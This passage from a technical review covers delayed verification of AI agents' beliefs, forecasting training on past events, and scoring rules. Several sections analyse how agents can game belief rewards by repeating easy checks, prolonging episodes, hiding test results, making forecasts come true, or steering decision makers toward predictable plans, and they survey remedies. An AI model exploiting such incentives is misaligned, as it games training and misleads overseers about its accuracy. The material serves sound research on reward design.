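Late verification causes three problems. The agent keeps acting on the belief until the check, so if the key doesn't fit, it has spent 19 steps on a plan that could never work. The fact may also change before the check, for example if somebody replaces the lock. And once the result arrives, training has to credit or penalize the step at which the agent formed the belief, which may be long before the step that revealed the answer. Training methods can help a good deal with assigning credit and somewhat with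 changing facts, but they can't stop an agent from acting on an error that nothing has revealed yet.

### ReBel's pending buffer

Tang and colleagues handle delays within an episode with a pending buffer. They define its contents at step t as

$$\mathcal{U}_t = \Bigl\{(p_k, t') \;\Big|\; b_{t',k}=1,\;\; t'\le t,\;\; \sum_{\tau=t'}^{t} m_{\tau,k}=0\Bigr\}$$

Each entry pairs a predicate p with the step t′ at which the agent stated it. The condition b = 1 means the agent marked p true. The masks sum to zero only if p could not be checked against any observation since t′. Once p can be checked, the entry leaves the buffer and ReBel assigns the result to step t′.

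Suppose the agent with four boxes believes throughout that the key is in box 3, but opens boxes 1 and 2 first because they are closer. At step 3 it opens box 3 and finds the key. The mask for this claim is 0, 0 and then 1, so after step 2 the buffer holds two entries, one for each time the agent made the claim. Finding the key confirms both entries and the claim at step 3, so all three steps get credit. If box 3 had been empty, all three claims would have counted as wrong.

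Sending the result back to the step that formed the belief matters because ReBel discounts later rewards by 5% per step. If the reward for a belief verified 20 steps later were assigned to the step that verified it, only about 36% of that reward would count toward the step that formed the belief. Waiting for verification doesn't delay training, since ReBel updates the model after the episodes have finished. A claim still in the buffer when the episode ends gets no reward.

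ReBel's reward is the share of checked claims that prove right, but Tang and colleagues don't specify how to include a result that arrives late. The choice affects what the agent should claim. Suppose two of three claims at a step prove right immediately, and the agent also marks a fourth predicate true, though this can't be checked yet. If ReBel recomputes the share when the result arrives, the fourth claim raises the average reward only if it has more than a 2/3 chance of being right. If ReBel adds the late result to the existing reward, the claim raises the average reward if it has any chance of being right.

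The buffer, as defined, stores only predicates that the agent marked true, so marking the fourth predicate false brings no later reward or penalty in either case. If the agent denies at step 1 that the key is in box 3 and finds it there at step 6, it never receives a penalty for the denial at step 1. ReBel does score the agent's belief about box 3 at step 6, so an agent that persists in the denial is penalized, but only at that step. An agent that marks every box as empty adds nothing to the buffer. Storing denials as well would fix this, and the paper's appendix describes a broader buffer that covers any predicate not yet observable.

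### When the mug moves before the check

The buffer also has no rule for facts that change during the wait, which could happen in a kitchen the agent shares with someone else.

| Step | Where the mug is | What the agent claims | What the agent then sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Countertop 2 | The mug is on countertop 2 | An empty cabinet |
| 2 | Countertop 2 | The same | An empty drawer |
| 3 | The sink, where somebody has put it | The same | A fridge without a mug |
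| 4 | The sink | The same | Countertop 2, without a mug |

The agent's claim was true at steps 1 and 2 and false at steps 3 and 4. The last observation contradicts the claim, and the buffer applies this result to all four steps, so training penalizes two true beliefs. Training can also reward a false belief. An agent that wrongly believed the mug was in the sink at step 1 would get full credit if somebody put it there before the agent looked.

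Bayes' rule shows how much an old claim can differ from a new observation. Suppose the evidence at step 1 gave an 80% chance that the mug was on countertop 2. At each step there is a 10% chance that somebody takes it away, and nobody brings a mug to the countertop. If the mug was there at step 1, the chance that it is gone four steps later is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. If it wasn't there, the countertop is certain to have no mug. After seeing no mug, the probability that the original claim was true is therefore

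$$\frac{0.8\times 0.344}{0.8\times 0.344+0.2\times 1}=0.58$$

The claim was still more likely true than false, but the buffer would score it as wrong.

In ALFWorld, only the agent moves things, and it can't pick up a mug without seeing where the mug was. But its own actions can still change a fact before any observation checks it. If the predicates included "mug 1 is dirty", the agent might correctly believe this from when it picked up the mug until it washed it. The first relevant observation could be the report that it cleaned the mug, and a simple verifier would treat that report as evidence that the mug had been clean all along.

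A simulator that records its past avoids the problem, because the trainer can compare each claim with the state at the time the agent made it. Without such a record, the trainer could either score the claim by the 58% or discard the entry once something might have changed the fact, which leaves fewer claims to learn from.

### What delay costs a learner

ReBel can wait until the end of an episode because its episodes last at most 30 steps. An agent that keeps learning while it works has to make new predictions before the outcomes of its earlier ones are available. Theorists measure the reward lost to this delay with regret, the total reward of the best fixed strategy in hindsight minus the learner's total reward.

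Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002), in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences*, studied the case in which the world may produce any sequence of outcomes, including the worst possible one. Their solution for a delay of d steps is to run d + 1 copies of a learner in rotation. With a delay of two steps, one copy predicts at steps 1, 4 and 7, another at steps 2, 5 and 8, and a third at steps 3, 6 and 9. Each copy knows the result of its last prediction before it makes the next one, so it never experiences the delay. But it learns from only a share of the predictions. If a learner's regret after n predictions is at most f(n) without delay, the regret of all the copies together is at most

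$$(d+1)\; f\!\left(\frac{n}{d+1}\right)$$

For many problems f(n) grows like √n, and a delay of d steps then multiplies the bound by √(d + 1). No strategy has a better guarantee, even when the learner can see afterwards what every option would have earned, because an opponent can hold the outcomes constant for d + 1 steps and then change them. The learner then sees each set of outcomes only after it has changed.

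Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, extended this to delays that vary, by adding a new copy whenever all the existing ones are waiting. The bound then depends on the largest number of predictions awaiting results at one time. They also showed that delay does much less harm if the outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution. In that case, the learner can keep a queue of late results for each option and treat them as if they had just arrived, since their order doesn't matter. The expected regret is at most

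$$\mathbb{E}[R_n^{\text{no delay}}]+\sum_i \Delta_i\,\mathbb{E}[G^*_{i}]$$

where Δ is how much less option i earns on average than the best option, and G* is the largest number of results for that option that are missing at one time.

In this example, the delay is 24 steps. For the worst case, f(n) is exactly √n. For the fixed distribution, there are two options whose average rewards differ by 0.5, and the bound is Joulani and colleagues' for UCB1, a standard algorithm that chooses the option with the highest optimistic estimate. Without delay, that bound is 8 log n / 0.5 + 3.5 × 0.5.

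| Outcomes | Predictions | Bound without delay | Bound with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 10,000 | 100 | 500 |
| Worst case | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Fixed distribution | 10,000 | 149 | 161 |
| Fixed distribution | 1,000,000 | 223 | 235 |

The delay multiplies the worst-case bound by five, so the learner needs 25 times as many predictions for the same guarantee on average regret. With a fixed distribution, the delay adds 12 however long the learner continues. (The two settings use different formulas, so their bounds are not comparable with each other.)

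Joulani and colleagues could not prove that delay must multiply regret when the learner sees only the result of the option it chose, and later work shows that it need not. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives the optimal worst-case order for this setting as √(TK) + √D, for T predictions, K options and delays that sum to D. With 10,000 predictions, 100 options and a delay of 24 for each prediction, this is about 1,000 + 490, whereas multiplying the 1,000 by five would give 5,000. Delay adds to the regret here too, but the added term keeps growing as the learner makes more predictions.

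Late verification therefore does fairly little harm in a stable world, where an old result is still informative, and more harm if the world changes during the wait. These results cover only the harm from learning slowly. They compare the learner with fixed strategies on the same outcomes, so they leave out how an early mistake may change the situations an agent meets later.

### Training on events that have already happened

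Some claims, such as forecasts of court decisions or elections, take weeks to settle. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) avoid the wait by training on past events and hiding the outcomes from the model. All four of the paper's authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose platform generated the data. Turtel also led the comparison of five scoring rules.

The trainers choose a cutoff date and generate a yes-or-no question about a later event, using only news published before the cutoff. The model being trained sees only this older news and samples four forecasts. A separate language model, the resolver, reads later sources and decides whether the event happened. It doesn't see the forecasts, and training doesn't change it. Each forecast earns the logarithmic score, and its advantage is that score minus the average of the four. Because the trainers settle every question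 before training starts, training doesn't have to wait for outcomes, even though the events took days or weeks to resolve.

Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 5,120 questions with cutoffs between July 2024 and January 2025. They tested it on 500 generated questions and 293 human-written questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, all with later cutoffs.

| Model | Metaculus: Brier loss | Metaculus: calibration error | Generated: Brier loss | Generated: calibration error |
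|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| The same, combining seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

Training reduced the Brier loss by 27% on Metaculus questions and by 19% on the generated questions. On Metaculus, it also halved the calibration error, and the trained model beat one seven times its size. But the untrained model's logarithmic score on Metaculus was −0.721, worse than the −0.693 it would have earned by always answering 50%, so some of the gain may have come from learning to be less confident.

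### Leaked answers and missing questions

Training on past events works only if the model has no information from after the forecast date. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish feature leakage, where the evidence contains such information, from parametric leakage, where the model's original training data included the outcome. A news article updated after the event but still carrying its old date would cause feature leakage. Turtel and colleagues exclude articles with missing or ambiguous dates and use only events that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff.

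Leakage can teach a model the wrong probabilities as well as inflate its test scores. Suppose a certain kind of evidence supports a 60% probability for an event, but leaked hints let the model pick the right answer 90% of the time in training. A proper scoring rule will reward it for reporting 90%. When the model forecasts real future events, the hints are gone, and its overconfidence adds 0.09 to the expected Brier loss.

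Unresolved questions cause a different problem, because discarding them can skew the training data. Turtel and colleagues discard any question that the resolver can't settle with high confidence, but some outcomes are easier to settle than others. For example, newspapers usually report a completed merger but may not report that a planned one never happened. Suppose 40 of 100 planned mergers happen, and the resolver can confidently settle 95% of those but only half of the other 60. The trainer keeps 38 successes and 30 failures, so 56% of the mergers in the training data succeed, and a model trained with a proper scoring rule will learn that figure instead of 40%.

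Collecting the data too early has a similar effect. If the question is whether two companies will merge by December, a merger may be known in March, but the lack of one can't be confirmed until December. A dataset of such questions built in June would contain only the mergers.

A test set built the same way would contain the same bias, so it would not reveal it. The human-written Metaculus questions are a better check, and the improvement on them suggests the model learned more than the quirks of the generated questions. A trainer could also investigate a random sample of the dropped questions by hand and give the under-represented outcomes more weight. In the merger example, dividing the 38 successes by 0.95 and the 30 failures by 0.5 recovers the original 40 and 60.

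### Several forecasts of the same event

In October 2026, Ye, Zhang and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Amazon extended this approach in *ALPHABET*. They train an agent that searches for its own evidence and forecasts the same event on several dates. On each date, its search returns only articles published by then. They score each forecast against the final outcome with the Brier score, so one event can teach the agent what to believe early, with little evidence, and later, with more. If the event happens, an honest early forecast of 40% scores worse than a later one of 85%, even when each was the best forecast for its date.

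The training set had 1,028 events from Polymarket, a prediction market, and 3,965 event-date pairs. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, and tested it on two benchmarks of later events, Forecast-Dojo and FutureX. The Brier loss here adds the squared errors over all possible answers, so it can be as high as 2. Giving every answer the same probability gives a loss of 0.771 on Forecast-Dojo and 0.680 on FutureX.

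| Training | Forecast-Dojo: Brier loss | Forecast-Dojo: accuracy | FutureX: Brier loss | FutureX: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.731 | 41.6% | 0.612 | 51.3% |
| One date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% | 0.540 | 53.2% |
| Several dates, with a notebook | 0.630 | 49.3% | 0.545 | 55.2% |
| Several dates, without a notebook | 0.626 | 50.5% | 0.528 | 57.9% |

On Forecast-Dojo, training on several dates helped most with distant events. Compared with training on one date, it reduced the loss by 0.072 for forecasts more than two weeks ahead and by 0.017 for those within three days. Both agents had the same computing budget per update, but the one trained on several dates practised on almost four times as many different situations. Some of its advantage may come from this variety, and a comparison with 3,965 separate events would help test that.

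The notebook carries the agent's beliefs and evidence from one date to the next, but it didn't improve the forecasts. Ye and colleagues suggest that the problem is credit assignment. They reward each date separately, so a note written in the first week receives no reward for improving a forecast in the fourth. ReBel's buffer tries to solve this problem for its predicates.

Ye and colleagues tested what the agent had learned by giving the same models the articles it found before and after training and comparing their forecasts. The articles found after training reduced the loss by 0.011 to 0.016, depending on which model read them. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model's loss was about 0.06 lower. Most of the gain therefore came from better turning evidence into probabilities, and a smaller part from finding better evidence.

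### Scoring today's forecast against tomorrow's

If the final outcome will take a long time to arrive, a trainer can use an earlier signal that predicts it. *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (2018) does this to predict activity in GitHub repositories and engagement with items in a marketplace. In both cases, its best forecaster used such signals and beat one that waited for the outcomes.

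The agent's own next forecast can also serve as the early signal. This is the idea of temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton set out in 1988. If q is the forecast on day t and s is a step size between 0 and 1, the update is

$$q_t \leftarrow q_t + s\,(q_{t+1}-q_t)$$

and on the last day the outcome, 1 or 0, takes the place of the next forecast. If the agent says 50% on Monday and 70% on Tuesday, a step size of 0.1 moves its forecast for situations like Monday's to 52%, without waiting for the event.

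The method makes sense because a correct forecast equals the average of the correct forecasts that may follow it, weighted by their likelihood. In the cups task, the probability that the cylinder is under cup 4 starts at 1/4. Three times in four, lifting cup 1 reveals nothing, which raises the probability to 1/3. Otherwise, it reveals the cylinder, which lowers the probability to 0. The weighted average of these two outcomes is still 1/4.

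Learning from the next forecast can also reduce the influence of luck. Suppose a new position in a game leads to a familiar one that players lose nine times in ten, but this time the player wins. Scoring the new position against the familiar one's 10% win rate gives a better estimate than scoring it against this single win, which would make it look excellent.

This depends on the later forecast being right. Suppose an agent forecasts an event on each of five days and always says 70%, but events of this kind never happen. With a step size of 0.5, its forecasts change as follows.

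| Events completed | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.09 |

Each of the first four forecasts matched the next one, so the first event corrected only the last day's forecast. The correction moves back one day per event, so after three events the forecast for day 1 is still 70%. Scoring every day against the outcome would have brought all five forecasts down to 9% by then. Sutton's method has a setting, λ, that mixes the two approaches. At 0 the method uses only the next forecast, and at 1 it is equivalent to waiting for the outcome.

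If a trainer rewarded an agent only for agreement between consecutive forecasts, the agent could earn a perfect score by repeating the same number and ignoring new evidence. Temporal-difference learning avoids this by treating the later forecast as fixed and moving only the earlier one towards it. But the last forecast must still be trained on the actual outcome. If the events never resolve, the forecasts can come to agree on any value, whether or not it is accurate.

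## When the agent's actions decide what is checked and what comes true

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome, such as a weather forecaster, gets the best expected score by reporting honestly. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecast does not affect the outcome, an assumption McCarthy stated in 1956. This assumption fails for an agent that acts, because the agent can make a claim true or false after stating it. The agent also chooses where to look, which determines which claims its observations can settle.

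### Looking where the answer is already known

Suppose the agent with four boxes has found box 2 empty, so the key is equally likely to be in box 1, 3 or 4. Before opening a box, the agent states whether the key is inside, and it gets a consistency reward of 1 if the observation agrees. If it opens box 2 again, it can say "empty" and be certain of the reward. If it opens box 1, "empty" is still its best claim, but it will be right only two times in three. The consistency reward therefore favours opening box 2 again, even though the agent learns nothing from doing so.

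The agent is also rewarded for finding the key, so its best strategy depends on η, the weight of the consistency reward. If the key is worth 1 and each step of delay reduces later rewards by 5%, as in ReBel, then opening boxes 1, 3 and 4 in turn is worth 0.95 + 1.28η on average. The first term comes from the key and the second from correct claims along the way. Looking in box 2 once more beforehand adds η but delays these rewards by a step, which reduces their value by 5%. The extra look is worthwhile if η is above about 0.051. The same comparison applies after every look, so above this threshold the agent does best by looking in box 2 until it has just enough steps left to find the key.

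One remedy is to reward a change in belief instead of agreement, as Auzina and colleagues do. A second look in box 2 doesn't change any probabilities, so its reward is zero. Opening box 1 gives a reward of 0.41 if the box is empty and 1.10 if the key is there. Another remedy is to check every claim at every step, regardless of where the agent looks, but this requires a simulator or some other access to the hidden state.

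Boeken and colleagues discuss a third remedy, which Chen and others proposed in 2011. The trainer divides each score by the probability that the agent would make that check. Suppose the agent looks in box 2 again with probability 0.9 and opens box 1 with probability 0.1. Its average reward for agreement is 0.97, compared with 0.83 if it chose each box half the time. After the division, the average reward is 1 + 2/3 in both cases, so the agent gains nothing by favouring the easy check. But the method works only if every check has some chance of happening, and the score for a check with a 1% chance is multiplied by 100 when it happens. Hudson (2024) objects in *Joint Scoring Rules* that arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of training data.

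### Longer and shorter episodes

The agent can earn a reward for agreement at every step, so this reward can also encourage it to take longer. With the same 5% discount, the rewards for full agreement add up to 15.7 over thirty steps and 6.7 over eight. If the reward for success is 1, an agent that succeeds at step 30 instead of step 8 loses 0.47 of its discounted task reward but gains 9.0η in agreement reward. Delay therefore increases its total discounted reward if η is above 0.053.

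A penalty for mismatches has the opposite effect. Suppose an agent expects to be wrong on half its steps, and each error subtracts η from its reward. Over eight steps, the penalties total 3.4η on average, while success at step 8 adds 0.70. If η is above 0.21 and the task allows the agent to give up, it does better to do so immediately.

ReBel rewards agreement, but its episodes shortened from 29.9 steps to 9.2. The incentive to delay was evidently too weak to outweigh the benefit of finishing the task, though the episodes might have been even shorter without that incentive.

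In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell found a condition under which an added reward never changes which policy is best. The trainer gives each situation h a number Φ(h), called its potential, and adds

$$F(h_t,h_{t+1})=\gamma\,\Phi(h_{t+1})-\Phi(h_t)$$

at each step, where γ is the discount (0.95 here) and the potential is 0 once the episode has ended. Added up over an episode, with discounting, every potential except the first cancels out. The total is −Φ of the starting situation, whatever the agent does. For any other kind of added reward, Ng and colleagues could construct a task in which it changes the best policy. They describe a program that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle and earned a reward for moving towards its goal, with no penalty for moving away. It learned to ride in small circles near the start.

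In the four-box example, the potential could be the share of boxes the agent has ruled out. After the agent finds box 2 empty, the potential is 1/4. Looking there again adds 0.95 × 1/4 − 1/4 = −0.0125 to the reward, while opening another empty box adds 0.95 × 1/2 − 1/4 = 0.225. These additions immediately reward the agent for searching, but they cancel by the end of the episode, so the agent gains nothing by prolonging it.

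The reward used by Auzina and colleagues resembles this form but gives zero instead of a penalty whenever the probability falls. An agent whose probability for the right answer rose from 1/4 to 1/2, fell back and rose again would collect the reward for that rise twice, like the bicycle riding in circles.

The guarantee also limits what shaping can teach. The agent described earlier, which falsely claims to be certain where the key is but searches as well as an honest agent, earns the same task reward as the honest one. Potential-based shaping adds the same total to both, so it favors neither. An added reward can correct the false confidence only by giving the honest agent a higher total, and such a reward doesn't meet the guarantee's condition.

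### The dark room

An agent rewarded only for correct predictions would do best in surroundings that never change. Critics raised this problem for the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living things act to keep their surprise low. A dark, silent room is very easy to predict, so the theory seems to imply that animals should find one and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark's main reply, in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), is that surprise depends on what a creature expects. An animal that expects to eat and move around would find a long stay in a dark room very surprising.

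Under this reply, the trainer of an artificial agent must supply the right expectations. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, represents an agent's preferences as a probability distribution over observations, and the logarithm of that distribution is a reward function. An agent that "expects" food is therefore the same as one that earns a reward for it. The expectation keeps the agent out of the dark room by serving as a task reward.

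Another reply adds a reward for information. In active inference, the theory of action based on Friston's principle, the agent chooses actions by how well the expected observations match its preferences and how much it expects them to change its beliefs. The information reward is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the belief after the observation and the belief before it. This reward is zero for staying in a dark room or looking in box 2 again. For opening box 1 it is 0.64, the probability-weighted average of log 3 if the key is there and log 1.5 if it isn't.

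Wei shows that this term can also distract the agent from its task. Suppose a fifth box contains a slip of paper with a random number from 1 to 100, unrelated to the key. Reading it adds log 100, or 4.6, about seven times as much as opening box 1. An agent that plans perfectly for the task reward doesn't need the bonus, since it already values information by the reward it will lead to. According to Wei's analysis, the bonus helps an agent that plans as if it would learn nothing from later observations, because it partly corrects that mistake.

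### Forecasts that change the outcome

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If readers learn that a run is likely, they withdraw their money and make it more likely. Researchers call such forecasts performative. Let q be the published probability and f(q) the probability of a run after publication. Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast honest if f(q) = q, so that it matches the forecaster's belief after publication. Their example uses

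$$f(q)=q-\tfrac{3}{2}\,(q-0.1)(q-0.6)(q-0.9)$$

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest. An honest forecast has an average Brier reward of −q(1 − q), which is −0.09 at both 10% and 90%. The score therefore gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the forecast that keeps the bank safe. But neither of these is the best forecast. Announcing a run as certain makes one happen 94.6% of the time and raises the average reward to −0.054.

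Exaggeration pays even when forecasts have less influence. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considers a forecast that moves the probability part of the way towards itself:

$$f(q)=\alpha q+(1-\alpha)p$$

Here p is the original probability and α is the strength of the influence. The only honest forecast is p. For p = 0.7 and the Brier reward, the best forecasts are as follows.

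| Influence α | Forecast with the highest reward | Probability after the forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.703 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.745 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The Brier score squares the error, so it penalizes a small exaggeration very little. But the exaggeration also moves the event's probability closer to 0 or 1, in direct proportion to its size, and forecasts of more certain events score higher. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule rewards dishonest forecasts in some situations, even where only one forecast is honest and changing the forecast changes the event's probability by a smaller amount. If f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that an honest forecast between 0 and 1 scores highest is zero.

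They also limit how large the error can be. For an event with two outcomes, if the best forecast is strictly between 0 and 1, the limit becomes an equation:

$$q-f(q)=f'(q)\,\frac{g(q)}{g'(q)}$$

The first factor, f′(q), is the forecast's influence. The function g is the slope of the average reward for honest forecasts. For the Brier score, g is 2q − 1 and its slope, g′, is 2. With α = 0.2, the best forecast is 0.767 and its error is 0.2 × 0.533 / 2, or 0.053, as in the table. Oesterheld and colleagues found that errors above 5 to 10 percentage points were common in simulations with an equivalent rule.

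Based on the equation, one remedy is to choose a rule with a small ratio g/g′. If g grows as e to the power of 20q, the ratio is 1/20 everywhere, and even with α = 0.5, the best forecast is 0.75 when the event has a probability of 0.725. But this rule penalizes a small error near 90% about nine million times as heavily as the same error near 10%, so in practice training would barely correct low forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that suitable rules can bring yes-or-no forecasts as close to honest as one likes, but that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

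To correct this, Chan adds an audit that imposes an expected penalty, which grows with the distance between the forecast q and p. If the penalty is (q − p)² and α is 0.2, the best forecast falls from 0.767 to 0.725. A penalty ten times as large lowers it to 0.704, but no finite penalty makes it exactly 0.7 while the proper score remains. Chan therefore replaces the score with a fixed payment. The forecaster can then influence only the audit penalty, so its best forecast is p. However, the audit requires some knowledge of p, and Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

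The forecaster's training method may matter more than the scoring rule. Suppose a trainer publishes a forecast of 1 under α = 0.5, observes that the event happens 85% of the time, and fits the next forecast to that frequency as if the forecast had no effect on it. Repeating this gives forecasts of 0.85, 0.775 and 0.738, which approach the honest forecast of 0.7. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods of this kind lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts. ANTE's prediction loss is similar, because it treats the observed result as given and doesn't reward the command for being easy to predict. ReBel's consistency reward, however, also trains the action, so it can reinforce an action for making the belief come true.

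### Forecasting a result and then causing it

An agent that forecasts the result of its own command has more control over the outcome than a newspaper does. Suppose an ANTE agent can run a command whose test will pass or one whose test will fail. It writes "pass" or "fail" at random, then runs the matching command. Its forecast is always right, even though the result was completely uncertain before it wrote the forecast.

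Ge and colleagues describe this steering with a quantity I, the information that the written forecast and decision carry about the outcome beyond everything the agent had read and written before. If the agent would run the same command whatever it wrote, I is 0. In the example it is log 2, or 0.69. They prove that the expected payoff after the agent has written its forecast differs from the payoff implied by its probabilities by at most, on average,

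$$U\sqrt{2(\delta+I)}$$

where U is the largest possible payoff or penalty, and δ is the divergence between the true probabilities before the forecast and those the model gave. In the example, the model can give each result a probability of 1/2 and be exactly right, so δ is 0 and the prediction loss has nothing to correct. At those odds, an agent that trusts its forecast should expect to lose about 0.006. Because it makes the forecast come true, it earns 0.05 every time.

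A good agent should often steer, as when it plans an edit, predicts that the test will pass and makes the edit work. The danger is that ANTE rewards a correct forecast of failure as much as a correct forecast of success, provided the command finishes cleanly. The reward of 1 for resolving the issue should usually outweigh the 0.05 for correctly forecasting a failure the agent caused. Ge and colleagues use I in their analysis, but their training objective does not penalize it.

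ANTE closes one loophole by never giving the decision bonus for a forecast of "no result". An agent can write a test command that hides the result, which would make that forecast always right. An unsure agent still has a small incentive to hide the result, because an inconclusive test scores 0, whereas abstaining on a conclusive one lowers the score by 0.02.

### Forecasts for each possible action

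If a forecast affects events only through the action someone takes in response, the forecaster can make a separate forecast for each action. Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with an epidemic. Suppose policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always prevents them. Then no single forecast can be right, because a high one leads to distancing and few infections, while a low one leads to no distancing and many infections. But the forecaster can correctly say that there will be many infections without distancing and few with it.

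However, only the forecast for the chosen action is checked against an outcome, which gives the forecaster a new way to gain. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm, one plan succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%, and a decision maker takes the plan with the higher forecast.

| Forecast for the better plan | Forecast for the worse plan | Plan taken | Average Brier reward |
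|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | The better one | −0.25 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | The worse one | −0.19 |

The false forecast leads the decision maker to choose the more predictable plan, and no outcome reveals that the forecast was false because nobody tries the better plan. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this kind of manipulation in general, and they propose two ways to address the problem.

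Their first solution rewards the forecaster with what the decision maker gains, plus a small proper score. If success is worth 1, the forecaster receives 0.5 for the true forecast and 0.25 for the false one. The added score ensures that the forecast for the chosen plan is accurate, but its weight must be smaller than the difference in value between any two plans. Otherwise, the forecaster could receive more for a worse plan that is easier to predict. The weight of ReBel's consistency reward has a similar limit, which is tighter in long episodes because the agent can collect the reward many times.

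The second solution removes the advantage of predictable events. The average Brier loss is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), and only the first part is the forecaster's fault. With n outcomes under the same forecast and action, of which a share p̂ are successes, the trainer can estimate that part as

$$(\hat p-q)^2-\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n-1}$$

A true forecast has an average loss of 0 whichever plan the decision maker takes. The false forecast for the better plan also has an average loss of 0, because nobody takes that plan, but it no longer scores better than a true one. The method needs at least two outcomes for each action taken, so it is better suited to a simulator that can rerun a command than to an event that can't be repeated.

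Hudson's solution is to have two or more forecasters compete. Each one's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others, and the decision maker believes the most favourable forecast for each plan. Suppose one forecaster truthfully gives the better plan 50% and the other gives it 20%. The decision maker takes that plan, and their scores average −0.25 and −0.34, so their average rewards are +0.09 and −0.09. If both say 20%, the decision maker takes the worse plan and both get a reward of 0, but either could gain 0.09 by switching to the true 50%. Neither forecaster benefits from steering the decision maker to a plan that is easier to forecast, because that would raise both scores equally.

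Hudson proves that if the forecasters know the true probabilities, the decision maker takes the best plan and has an honest forecast for it in every equilibrium, meaning every set of forecasts where no forecaster gains by changing its own. In a toy environment, models trained this way didn't learn to manipulate the choice. The training also removed manipulation that models had already learned, and it worked faster than removing the incentive to manipulate. The result is less reassuring for two copies of one model, which may make the same mistake and so never correct each other.

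Turtel and colleagues' training is close to Hudson's scheme, because subtracting the group's average score from each forecast's score gives Hudson's reward multiplied by (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of forecasts. ReBel and ANTE compare attempts that each have their own outcomes, so an attempt can still score better by making its surroundings more predictable. Turtel and colleagues' forecasts are also about past events, which they can't affect. However, Hudson warns that a model trained on historical data might start to manipulate outcomes once it knows that its forecasts influence them.

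### Rewards that depend on what the agent cannot change

*‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes ways to make a reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to cause or prevent it. Stuart Armstrong had written about the idea in 2010. In the paper's example, a robot at a concert is supposed to give wristbands to adults at the door and later serve drinks to people wearing them. It is rewarded for serving the drinks, so it does best by giving everyone a wristband.

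One method replaces the event with what would have happened under a fixed default policy. The robot earns a reward for serving a drink only if the customer would have received a wristband under a policy of checking everyone's identity card. That depends on the customer's age, which the robot can't change. A second method uses cases beyond the robot's influence. Humans check 1% of customers at random, and only those customers count towards the drinks reward. The robot doesn't know in advance whom they will check, so it does best by treating every customer correctly.

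The second method would also work for the agent with four boxes. After the agent states its beliefs, the trainer could open a random box in a copy of the simulator and score the claim about that box. The agent's choice of box would then not affect which claim the trainer checks.

A third method makes an agent act as if some event could never happen, by keeping its reward constant whenever the event occurs. For example, the newspaper could withhold a random share of its forecasts and score only those. The forecaster would then earn the same reward for every published forecast, so it would gain nothing from causing a bank run. But it would report how likely a run is if nobody reads the forecast, and that probability may be wrong once people do.

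A fourth method adds a correction when the reward changes. After the robot has given out the wristbands, the correction cancels whatever the robot could expect to gain from them at the bar, so it assigns them correctly at the door and still serves drinks properly later. The paper proves that these methods work for agents that know how their world behaves, but a language model in training doesn't have that knowledge.

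### What researchers have tried

Researchers have tested only some of these remedies in training.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding gains in the probability of the right answer (Auzina and colleagues) | Repeating easy checks | Trained language models |
| Training forecasts on results treated as fixed (Ge and colleagues) | Choosing commands for being predictable | Trained coding agents |
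| Withholding the bonus for "no result" (Ge and colleagues) | Hiding test results | Trained coding agents |
| Competing forecasters (Hudson) | Steering the choice of action | Theorems and training in a toy environment |
| Potential-based shaping (Ng and colleagues) | Prolonging or ending episodes | Theorem and small grid-world experiments |
| Estimating the forecaster's share of the loss (Boeken and colleagues) | Favouring predictable actions | Theorem and synthetic data |
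| Paying for the result plus a small score (Boeken and colleagues) | Favouring predictable actions | Theorem |
| Special rules for yes-or-no forecasts (Oesterheld and colleagues) | Influencing the outcome | Theorem |
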